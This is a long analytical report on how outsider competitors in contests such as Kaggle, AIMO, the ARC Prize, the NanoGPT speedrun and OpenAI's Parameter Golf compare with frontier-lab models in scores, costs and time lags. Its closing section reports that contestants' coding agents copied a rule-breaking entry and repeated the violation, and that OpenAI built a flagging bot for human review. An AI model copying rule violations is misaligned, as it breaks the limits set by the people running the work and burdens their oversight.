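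The Kaggle and Google scores measure different things. Kaggle entries graded each eye on a five-step scale from healthy to most severe. Their score, the quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with the doctors' grades beyond what chance would produce. Its penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two grades, so grading the most severe case as healthy is penalised 16 times as heavily as being one step out. Google's headline task was to decide whether the patient needed to see a specialist. Its score was the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen eye with the disease above a randomly chosen one without it. A system could score 0.99 on Google's measure while often confusing neighbouring grades, which would lower its kappa.

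The labels differed too. Each Kaggle image had a single grade, while Google paid a panel of 54 doctors to grade each training image three to seven times. If each doctor is wrong about a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect system would score only 90% against one doctor's labels. It would score 97.2% against the majority vote of three doctors, which is wrong 2.8% of the time.

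In 2019, Mike Voets and colleagues tried to reproduce Google's result with public images, including the Kaggle images, which had only one grade each. On the type of measure Google used, their system scored 0.95 on the Kaggle images and 0.85 on a separate French set, where Google had reported 0.99. They suggested that the single grades might be one cause of the gap. If so, Google's advantage lay largely in its ability to pay for labels, which outsiders could not match through skill alone. The contest result came about 16 months before Google's paper, but the tasks and labels differed, so the dates don't show whether Graham was ahead of Google or behind.

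### Whether the gains are real

In a 2019 study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little sign that tuning to the public leaderboard had made gains like these illusory. The main exceptions were contests with small test sets, or with public and private data that differed in kind.

Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs, which had 1,785 scored entries. The public and private scores of the top 50 were close. The public scores tended to be slightly worse, apparently because the public set happened to contain more hard photographs.

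The winners' final entry in the Netflix Prize was 10.09% better than Cinematch, Netflix's own system, on the quiz set and 10.06% better on the test set. Netflix had divided the ratings at random between the two sets, with about 1.4 million in each. The two results were close even though contestants could submit once a day for almost three years, which should have given them many chances to overfit to the quiz set.

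Tuning sometimes decides the ranking. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in simulated particle collisions, one of the leaders adjusted his settings semi-automatically to raise his public score. He came first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). When researchers recalculated the results on resampled data, the winner's first place was secure, but second and third could easily have swapped. A team's exact rank near the top is therefore weaker evidence than the leading group's margin over the benchmark.

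In M5, the public data came from one month and the final data from the next, so a method could legitimately fit the first and fail on the second, as happened to teams that bet on a rise in June sales. Makridakis and colleagues found that 672 teams had submitted at least one forecast that beat the best benchmark, but for 257 of them that forecast didn't count because they had chosen a different one as their final entry. Organisations that adopt a contest entry face the same difficulty, since their data keep changing after the prize is awarded.

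### Who wins

The winners of these contests range from students to salaried researchers. The University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* names YeonJun In, an undergraduate at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, as the winner of first prize in M5. The winner had no experience in forecasting, according to the notes from the ceremony. Newcomers to Kaggle made up 22% of M5's participants and took 15 of the top 100 places, which suggests that experience helped, but not by much.

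The three researchers who held the lead for most of the Netflix Prize worked at AT&T Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, and had professional experience with large datasets. They were outsiders to Netflix but, like NVIDIA's contest winners, an in-house team at another company. Company teams may well have a larger advantage in the contests NVIDIA won, where entrants start by adapting large models, than in M5, where a student could compete on an ordinary computer.

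### What the clock leaves out

Netflix designed its dataset to fit in the memory of a typical laptop, so thousands of contestants could test ideas overnight at the same time. This helps explain why it took only six days for a contestant to beat Netflix's own system. For the same reason, similar speed is unlikely where one experiment costs thousands of dollars.

The six days also exclude the organiser's work. Netflix first had to choose the error measure, remove personal information, and divide the ratings into fair sets. The M5 organisers announced their contest more than two months before it opened. Researchers ordinarily spend much of their time deciding which question to ask and how to tell whether an answer is good, but contestants are given both. A lag counted from the opening day therefore measures how fast outsiders can improve a score that somebody else has defined.

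None of these contests had an in-house team working on the same problem over the same months, with a budget equal to the prize. The records can therefore show that outsiders beat an existing system, and how quickly, but not how much of the gain came from their skill and how much from giving a neglected problem fresh attention. Contests on problems that AI labs are also racing to solve come closer to a comparison with in-house teams.

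## Contest winners and frontier-lab models on the same hidden tests

Two contest series come closer to that comparison. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) sets mathematics problems, and the ARC Prize sets visual puzzles and games. Both run on Kaggle with secret test problems, and their organisers have also tested models from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Contestants run their entries offline on a few processors that Kaggle supplies, so they can use only downloadable models. The labs' models run in the labs' own data centers.

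### The AI Mathematical Olympiad

The trading firm XTX Markets set up AIMO in 2023 to encourage open models that can reason about mathematics. Each final test has 50 new problems in the style of school olympiads. All the answers are whole numbers, so a computer can mark them.

Team Numina won the first contest in 2024 by solving 29 of the 50 problems. The contest had 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. It was the first Kaggle contest for 392 of the participants, and 32 of them finished in the top 100. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, helped Numina.

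The second contest, which ended in 2025, had harder problems, and the winning NVIDIA team solved 34 of them. NVIDIA reports that the team started from Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it on millions of worked solutions. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote most of those solutions. During the test, the program made several attempts at each problem in parallel before choosing an answer.

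In March 2025 the AIMO organisers also gave 50 unseen problems to o3-preview, an early version of a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced but not yet released. They ran it at three levels of compute and ran the two best Kaggle models on better hardware than the contest allowed.

| System | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 43 |
| o3-preview, medium compute | 46 |
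| o3-preview, high compute | 47 |
| The two best Kaggle models, on better hardware | 35 |
| All 2,000 or more Kaggle teams together | 47 |

The crowd's total of 47 in the last row counts every problem that any team solved. Nobody could have used the crowd's programs to reach that score, so it doesn't show that the crowd had drawn level with OpenAI. Suppose 20 of 2,000 teams find the right answer to a hard problem and 300 others agree on the same wrong one. A vote would pick the wrong answer, and only someone with the answer key would know which 20 teams were right.

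Luck can also raise a pooled score. Answers in the second contest ran from 0 to 999, so if 2,000 teams each guessed at random, the chance that at least one was right on a given problem would be about 86%. Real teams share too much code for their guesses to be independent, which makes the effect smaller. The pooled score of 47 is best read as an upper limit on what perfect selection among the entries could have achieved, and 35 is the score to compare with o3-preview's.

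The size of the gap depends on how much each side spends per problem. OpenAI's o3-preview led the Kaggle models by 12 problems at its most expensive setting and by eight at its cheapest, so comparing systems at more similar costs closes about a third of the gap.

A 50-problem test is also noisy. A model that solves 70% of problems on average would usually score anywhere from 29 to 41, so the difference between 43 and 47 could easily be chance. A lead of eight problems is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since all the systems faced the same problems.

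### The third contest and its base models

Contestants improved quickly once better models became available to download. On 1 December 2025, early in the third AIMO contest, an anonymous forum poster noted that the public leaderboard had already reached 38 (Deleted User 968128, 2025, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*). The poster estimated that the largest model that would fit on the contest's hardware was roughly gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published that August. Contestants could therefore start from a model made by the company whose closed model had beaten them in March.

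Wizwand's *AIMO*, an aggregator of benchmark results, lists the winner of the third contest at 46 out of 50, and also lists a score of 43 for the same contest. The 46 is provisional because an aggregator is weaker evidence than an organiser's final ranking. If it is right, the winner fell one problem short of the 47 that, according to the forum post, would have brought a prize of almost $1.6 million.

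A score of 46 in 2026 would match o3-preview's score at medium compute in March 2025, which implies a lag of about a year. This is only a rough estimate because the two tests had different problems. If the later problems were harder, the true lag would be shorter.

By then the labs had moved on to the harder International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, which requires written proofs. An AIMO entry needs only the right number, which it can sometimes find through a pattern or a computer search without a proof. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO in July 2025, equivalent to five complete solutions out of six, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. A year later a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored the full 42.

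A June 2026 contest limited entrants to fully open base models, which come with their training data and code. This excluded the Alibaba and OpenAI models that many entrants in other contests relied on. Comparing scores on the same problems with and without this restriction would be a good way to measure how much contestants depend on companies that publish model weights.

### The ARC Prize up to 2025

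François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid and gets two attempts. Two people who attempted the hidden puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

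In the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The ARChitects, a group of academics, won the prize with 53.5% because the highest-scoring team chose not to publish its solution. ARC Prize also ran a public leaderboard that allowed closed models and about 1,000 times as much compute, but to the organisers' surprise, its scores stayed close to those in the Kaggle contest.

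In December 2024, the month ARC Prize announced its contest winners, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The advance came from a new kind of model, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Users of earlier closed models had not achieved similar results with extra compute alone. It is hard to say how long contestants needed to catch up, because the 2025 contest moved to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2.

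*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the competition between March and November 2025. NVIDIA's two-person team, NVARC, won with a score of 24.03%, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC adapted test-time training, the method the ARChitects had used to win in 2024, which briefly trains the model on each new puzzle's example pairs. The program can make more of these pairs by rotating the grids or swapping their colors. NVARC's main addition was a set of practice puzzles it had generated beforehand.

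NVIDIA said its small model, with 4 billion parameters, had beaten far larger and more expensive ones on the same benchmark. That lead was gone by ARC Prize's (2025) December review of the year. The best commercial model ARC Prize had verified was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, and a company called Poetiq had reached 54% with software built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) adds the figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower and more thorough system. The last column divides the cost per puzzle by the share of puzzles solved.

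| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC (contest winner) | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | $171 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | $57 |

The contest winner, NVARC, was by far the cheapest system and also the least accurate. A forecaster would place outsiders well behind on accuracy but ahead on cost. NVARC's designers built its method for a limit of 20 cents per puzzle, so these results don't show how well it would have done with $2.

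The contest entries and the labs' models also took slightly different tests. Kaggle entries receive their final scores on 120 private puzzles that never leave the organisers' control. Testing a closed model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers, so ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set of 120 for that. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk that the semi-private puzzles leak.

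Familiarity with the format is another problem. ARC Prize stores the colored grids as numbers, and its test instructions don't mention colors. Gemini 3 Deep Think still used the correct color names for the numbers in its reasoning, which suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize believes this exposure helped models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but can't say by how much. Contestants benefit too, since they train their models on thousands of artificial puzzles in the same format.

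### The ARC Prize in 2026

ARC Prize scheduled its 2026 contest for 25 March to 2 November, with separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and a new test, ARC-AGI-3. On 4 December the organisers announced that contestants had more or less solved ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won that track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from NVIDIA's 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

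Another entrant's account makes scores at this level credible. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each write and test a small program that implements the puzzle's rule. A later step inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

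The labs had reached this level earlier. ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers June to November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July. Contest submissions closed on 2 November, so Chen's score lagged by at most 116 days if GPT-5.6 was the first closed model to reach it. The best closed score had risen to 95.8% by mid-November.

Contestants also got better results from open-weight models than those models achieve on their own. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% in October, and Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 scored 60.4% in July. Qwen3.8-27B, small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 42.4%. A government that tracks only the scores of newly released open-weight models would underestimate what people can do with them a few months later.

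ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many actions that takes compared with a person. The labs' results vary widely with the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Some companies supply an adapter that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 to keeping that reasoning and to compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep playing.

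Tufa Labs, a private research lab, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Faisal's account puts that result alongside the scores of the labs' models.

| System | Software around the model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider's adapter | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Provider's adapter | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Standard harness | 81.2% |
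| Tufa Labs (contest winner) | Its own, on contest hardware | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Standard harness | 49.8% |

Whether contestants were ahead or behind depends on which model result they are compared with. Tufa Labs scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did with the standard harness, but contestants could design software for the games, while Astra had to use a general harness. Astra's result with the provider's adapter is therefore closer to a like-for-like comparison, and with that adapter it scored 100%.

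The lag also depends on the harness. With providers' own setups, GPT-6 had reached 99.95% by 2 September, which puts Tufa Labs about two months behind. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out a week after the contest closed. On that setup, contestants may have been slightly ahead of the labs when they submitted.

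The labs' models improved abruptly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month, and GPT-6 had almost solved the test by September. Contestants also improved quickly, though unevenly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes SARBLOH, an entry that scored 16.53 on the hidden games. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, a little above Tufa Labs' final score on the private games.

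### Outsiders who build on closed models

Poetiq is the clearest example of an outsider overtaking a lab with the lab's own model. In November 2025, using a Google model, it scored nine percentage points higher than Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 40% of the cost. According to The Decoder, a later version of Poetiq's software has a model write a program that solves the puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent attempts. The software can check programs against the example pairs in each puzzle, since a program that fails on them must be wrong.

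First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics problems whose solutions are unpublished, gave five systems the same ten problems in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 expert reviewers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that a team of academics built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888.

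Much of ProofCouncil's advantage may come from spending 50 times as much. OpenAI could presumably build an equivalent, but it hadn't entered one. A forecaster should therefore expect the best public result at any moment to be somewhat better than the labs' own published scores. How such methods spread still depends on the labs, because they can withdraw access to a closed model or copy the idea into their next product.

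Contestants now use closed models to do their research, which also blurs the boundary between outsiders and labs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program entered in the ARC contest that uses no neural network. Case and Danger acknowledge help from Anthropic's Claude models with code and research. Frieder ran his agents on the software behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of the recent speed of distributed research probably comes from the labs' products, even in contests where the finished entry has to run offline.

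### What the hardware limits explain

Contest hardware limits how long a model can work on each problem and how large the model can be.

Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 system had four L4 processors for twelve hours. Kaggle scores 240 puzzles in a run, so each puzzle gets the equivalent of 12 minutes on one processor. The 2025 contest cost of 20 cents per puzzle is consistent with renting such a processor for about $1 an hour. Labs have no such limit. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, while contestants had one processor for nine hours. If that processor rents for $2 an hour, the contest run costs $18, less than a thousandth as much.

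Memory matters as much as time. Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up about 352 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit form. Four L4s have 96 gigabytes in total. He removed some parts of the model and stored others with only three bits per number. At three bits throughout, the whole model would take up about 66 gigabytes. He then trained the compressed version to imitate the original, a form of distillation. A lab can run the full model, so this engineering only brings a contestant to the lab's starting point.

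In the AIMO test of March 2025, the top Kaggle models solved 35 problems on better hardware, compared with 34 for the winner of the contest. The two sets of problems differed, but a large effect from the hardware would probably have been visible. More time to think evidently did little for models of that size. Better hardware could still have helped contestants who knew about it in advance, because they could have chosen a larger model.

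The winning score in the ARC contests rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, even though both years allowed similar hardware. Better open-weight models explain much of the gain, along with the methods that earlier winners had published and a field that had grown to 8,466 teams across the two 2026 tracks. Tufa Labs won an interim prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest in June with a system based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team also credited better base models for its gains, along with the ability to process images, and found that its hand-designed tools made the model worse.

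First Proof's October test had no contest hardware limit, but it produced the widest gap. A system built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 spent about $2,000 on the ten problems and made major errors on every one. The reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading closed model of December 2025, which came out about seven months before Kimi K3. This was only one open-weight system, and a better harness might have helped it solve a few problems. But it spent more than 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra did on its own, so a shortage of compute during the test can't explain the result.

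Hardware limits explain most of the difference in cost but a smaller part of the difference in accuracy, which depends more on the quality of the models that contestants can download. Small models with good software can come close to the frontier on short, checkable problems such as ARC puzzles, but they do much worse on long proofs, which a program can't easily check.

### Company teams among the winners

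NVIDIA employees won both 2025 contests, the second AIMO and the ARC Prize. NVIDIA has thousands of the processors that other contestants have to rent, and Kaggle doesn't limit what a team spends before the test. Most hobbyists can't generate millions of worked solutions and train on them, so NVIDIA's results mainly measure how much ability a well-equipped company can fit into a small model.

Without NVIDIA, the best score in the 2025 ARC contest is the ARChitects' 16.53%, 21 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.5. NVIDIA, which came first, was about 14 points behind, so using the winning score to measure distributed research would understate the gap by about a third.

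The contests are still useful evidence, however, because their rules make company work available to everyone. ARC Prize requires prize winners to publish their solutions. Case and Danger combined NVIDIA's published system with their own program, which takes about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, and reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), which describes another 2026 entry, credits the NVIDIA team for its code and the Qwen team for its weights. NVIDIA had started from the ARChitects' work, so in two years the same method passed from academics to a company and then to independent contestants.

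The other winners are closer to what people usually mean by distributed research. Chen won about $450,000 in prizes in 2026, and Frieder is the sole author of the paper on his system. Individuals have also supplied original ideas. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the top ARC paper award in 2025 for a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues describe another entry, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, that solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. It starts with an untrained 76,000-parameter network for each puzzle and uses no data beyond that puzzle.

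Those tiny networks didn't win the contests, and they scored far below the labs' models. They matter because they used approaches that the labs had little commercial reason to explore, at a cost one researcher could afford. By 2026 a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than NVIDIA's winning entry had scored a year earlier with a model about 50 times larger.

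## Public records for training language models faster or smaller

Most systems that won the mathematics and ARC contests started from a model that a company had trained. Since 2024, people have also competed in public to train small language models from scratch, either in less time or to fit into less memory. They publish their code with every record, so anyone can trace where each improvement came from, which isn't possible from contest scores alone.

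### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in 45 minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. In the race that followed, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to reach a fixed quality target as fast as possible on the same chips. According to the project's home page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), they may change the model's design, the training method and the low-level code, but not the training text.

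The quality target is a loss of 3.28 on web text outside the training data. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^−3.28, or about 1 in 27. Results vary from run to run, so contestants must supply enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

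The speedrun has no closing date or final winner. Whoever sets a record gets the credit and publishes the code, and everyone else builds on it. A contest that pays only the final winner tends to discourage this kind of sharing.

| Date | Record time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's original program |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better settings and a newer way of encoding word positions |
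| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimizer, Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several design features from published research |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A newly released software tool for handling long texts |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Combined changes by six people |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | More than 50 further records, mostly small |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a table of word sequences |

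The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* ("WR" stands for world record) lists 16 changes behind that fall, with rough estimates of their effects. Ten changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved about nine.

### Where the speed came from

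By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 speedrun records. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified these records by where their ideas came from. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or software library, adapted ideas substantially changed existing work, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total gain |
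|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6x | 14% |

Speedups multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. The product of the three speedups is about 32, which matches the overall fall from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 31x), allowing for rounding.

Most of the gain came from catching up with published research. Karpathy had reproduced a model from 2019, and a lab training new models in 2024 would already have known many of the imported techniques. The 31-fold speedup in 22 months therefore greatly overstates the pace of new discovery. New inventions alone account for a speedup of about 1.3x a year. METR cites two analyses that put the whole field's gain since GPT-2 at 1.6x to 1.7x a year, though they count arithmetic operations instead of time.

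Inventions became more common over time. Muon was the only invented idea among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. But Muon alone made training 1.26 times faster, and the roughly 19 later inventions together added only about 1.27x. One METR researcher assigned the labels with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and someone else might classify borderline cases differently.

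In a second study, METR (2026) estimated that the records had taken about 1,650 hours of work up to April 2026, which is less than one person's working year and would cost about $250,000 at $150 an hour. METR based the estimate on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's judgment of the labor behind each published change. The first 19 records took about a fifth of the effort and made training 14 times faster, while the rest of the effort made it a further 2.3 times faster.

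METR also found that each 1% gain in speed took roughly eight times as much work when the improvement was invented rather than imported. This suggests roughly how much more work it takes to overtake than to match, at least for small models. METR's figure for imported ideas understates the total work behind them, because it leaves out the hours that researchers elsewhere spent discovering them.

The estimates of hours are rough. METR raised the AI model's figures by 58% to match what the two contributors remembered about six of their records. It left out background thinking, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year. Each contributor had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

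As on Kaggle, a few very able people supplied most of the gains. Ten of the 38 people who had set records by April 2026 accounted for 90% of the speedup. The list of records omits failed ideas and people who tried but never set a record, so readers who rely on it alone will overestimate how easily the gains came. Both contributors whom METR interviewed had spent most of their time on failures, and one had tinkered for about 20 hours before finding the first sign of a single improvement.

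### The fall to seven seconds

As the record training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1% of extra speed consistently took about 16 hours of work. Two records in 2026 broke that pattern. The first cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, partly by using a large table of common word sequences. Brunborg (2026) then extended the idea in *N-gram hinted language modeling* and reached 6.7 seconds.

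While the eight H100s train the model, the machine's CPUs are mostly idle. Brunborg uses them to process 37 billion tokens of text and record which token follows each *n*-gram (a run of *n* tokens). The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that appears too rarely for a model to memorize. For a few passages that appear only one to five times in the data, including a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, they cut the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the total gain, however, comes from stock phrases such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

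At METR's rate, cutting the record from 67.6 seconds to 6.7 would have taken some 3,700 hours of work (about 230 successive improvements of 1%), more than twice the total METR had counted since 2024. The record was still 79.7 seconds in June 2026, so contestants made this improvement in under five months. A forecast based on two years of steady speedrun records would have been far too slow, whereas forecasts based on the first year of the Netflix Prize were too fast.

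The new record may be weak evidence about large models. The speedrun's rules allow it, but the model now reaches the target partly by looking things up. A much larger model is trained on far more text and memorizes more of it unaided, so it would probably gain less from the hints. Predicting words from counts of earlier sequences is much older than neural networks, so the idea would probably count as adapted under METR's scheme.

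### Muon's path into large models

Muon is the clearest case of large developers adopting a method from outsiders. It is an optimizer, a rule for updating a model's weights after each batch of training text.

The weights in a layer form a grid of numbers. An optimizer's proposed change to the grid can be split into directions, each with its own strength. Usually a few directions are strong and the rest are weak, so the model learns mostly along the strong ones. Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales the change to each weight separately and leaves much of this imbalance in place. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so the model also learns along the weak ones.

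Doing this exactly would be too slow. Muon instead applies a cheap formula five times, and each pass turns a strength *x* into

3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

If one direction in a Muon update starts with a strength of 0.9 and another with 0.1, five passes bring them to 0.68 and 0.71. Jordan found that exact equality hardly mattered, and chose coefficients that lift weak directions as quickly as possible. Muon needed about a third less text than Adam to reach the same quality, and added less than 2% to the running time.

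Muon is based on a calculation that Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested as a way to speed up Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018. Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of their paper. Jordan and other contributors had worked out many of the practical details in an earlier race to train image classifiers. On 4 October 2024, Jordan and Bernstein used Muon to set the speedrun's third record.

In February 2025, less than five months after that record, Moonshot researchers reported that Muon worked at larger scale when they added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjusted the size of the updates for each grid. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and Zhipu, another open-weight lab, released GLM-4.5. According to METR, both models use Muon.

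Within about nine months, Muon went from a hobby speedrun to two of the largest open-weight models of the time. It first cut the speedrun's time by a fifth. If that saving carried over to a $5 million training run, it would be worth $1 million, four times METR's estimate of the cost of all the labor in the speedrun. But only a company could pay for the large test runs needed to check whether the saving carries over.

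Moonshot and Zhipu publish their methods, but the frontier labs mostly don't, so public records don't show whether those labs also took Muon from the speedrun or already had something similar. Outsiders were clearly ahead of the published research and of two open-weight labs, but not necessarily of the frontier labs.

### Small models and large ones

The speedrun's model has 124 million parameters, and METR warns that training it probably differs greatly from training a model with more than 100 billion. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's tricks are unlikely to work at large scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on how extreme the model's raw scores for the next token can become. Other tricks save time only on the chips that the rules require.

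In October 2024 Jordan scaled the speedrun's recipe up 12-fold, to 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest version of GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's recipe, a 2.5-fold saving. At the small size, the same recipe was between 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's. The cost of reaching a test score and the time taken to reach a loss aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that most of the gain survived at the larger size and some did not. Even the larger model had less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K2. Research on which innovations pay off only with large compute also suggests that some gains depend on scale.

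Contestants may also have overfit, since the speedrun has no hidden test set and they have tuned nearly a hundred records against the same public text. Jordan admits that this criticism is hard to refute. The successful move to 1.5 billion parameters is evidence against overfitting in the early records, but there is no comparable evidence for the late ones.

Outsiders had a similar advantage on small tasks in an earlier contest, DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers launched in 2017. Teams competed to train image classifiers to a fixed accuracy quickly and cheaply. The Verge reported in May 2018 that people from fast.ai, a non-profit that teaches machine learning, had taken the top three places for both speed and cost on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures. Their main technique was super-convergence, a training schedule that Leslie Smith, an engineer at the US Naval Research Laboratory,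 had developed and published himself. They needed just under three minutes, while the fastest team that didn't use the technique needed more than half an hour.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Google took the top three places for speed and the top two for cost, using up to 64 of its own chips together. The fast.ai team came fourth for speed and third for cost with a run on a single machine, which took three hours and cost $25. Clever training methods brought this outside team close to Google on cost, but they couldn't make up for Google's hardware advantage on speed.

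### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran a contest for small models, Parameter Golf, from 18 March to 30 April 2026. The rules limited the trained weights and training code to 16 megabytes combined, and training to ten minutes on eight H100s. The score was the average number of bits the model would need to store each byte of a fixed set of web text, so lower was better. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte.

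The baseline scored 1.2244 bits per byte. Within five days contestants had set 18 records and cut the score to 1.1228, about 8% lower, according to *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* (2026), a post by Runpod, which rented out the chips. One early entrant reached 1.206 just by training on longer stretches of text. Many leading entrants stored each weight with fewer bits, which let them fit more weights into the 16-megabyte limit.

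Part of the gain came from changes in how the models were tested. Some contestants lowered their scores by giving the model more of the preceding text during the test, without changing the model. Others kept training the model on test passages that had already been scored. The rules allowed both methods, so a lower score did not always mean a better model.

The contest drew far more people than the speedrun. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions in about six weeks, while the speedrun had 36 record-setters in 22 months. One reason was that OpenAI put up $1 million in computing credits. Eight H100s cost about $20 an hour, so a ten-minute training run cost a little over $3. Split evenly among 1,000 people, the credits would have paid for about 300 runs each.

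Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code on their own, were the other reason. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using them. OpenAI credits agents with making experiments cheaper and letting less experienced people take part. But many submissions were small changes to leading entries, so the 2,000 submissions represented far fewer independent attempts.

Errors also spread through the public code. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied it and repeated the violation. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, too many for its staff to inspect by hand, so it built a bot on Codex to flag suspicious ones for human review. It also reran each main-leaderboard entry before accepting the record.

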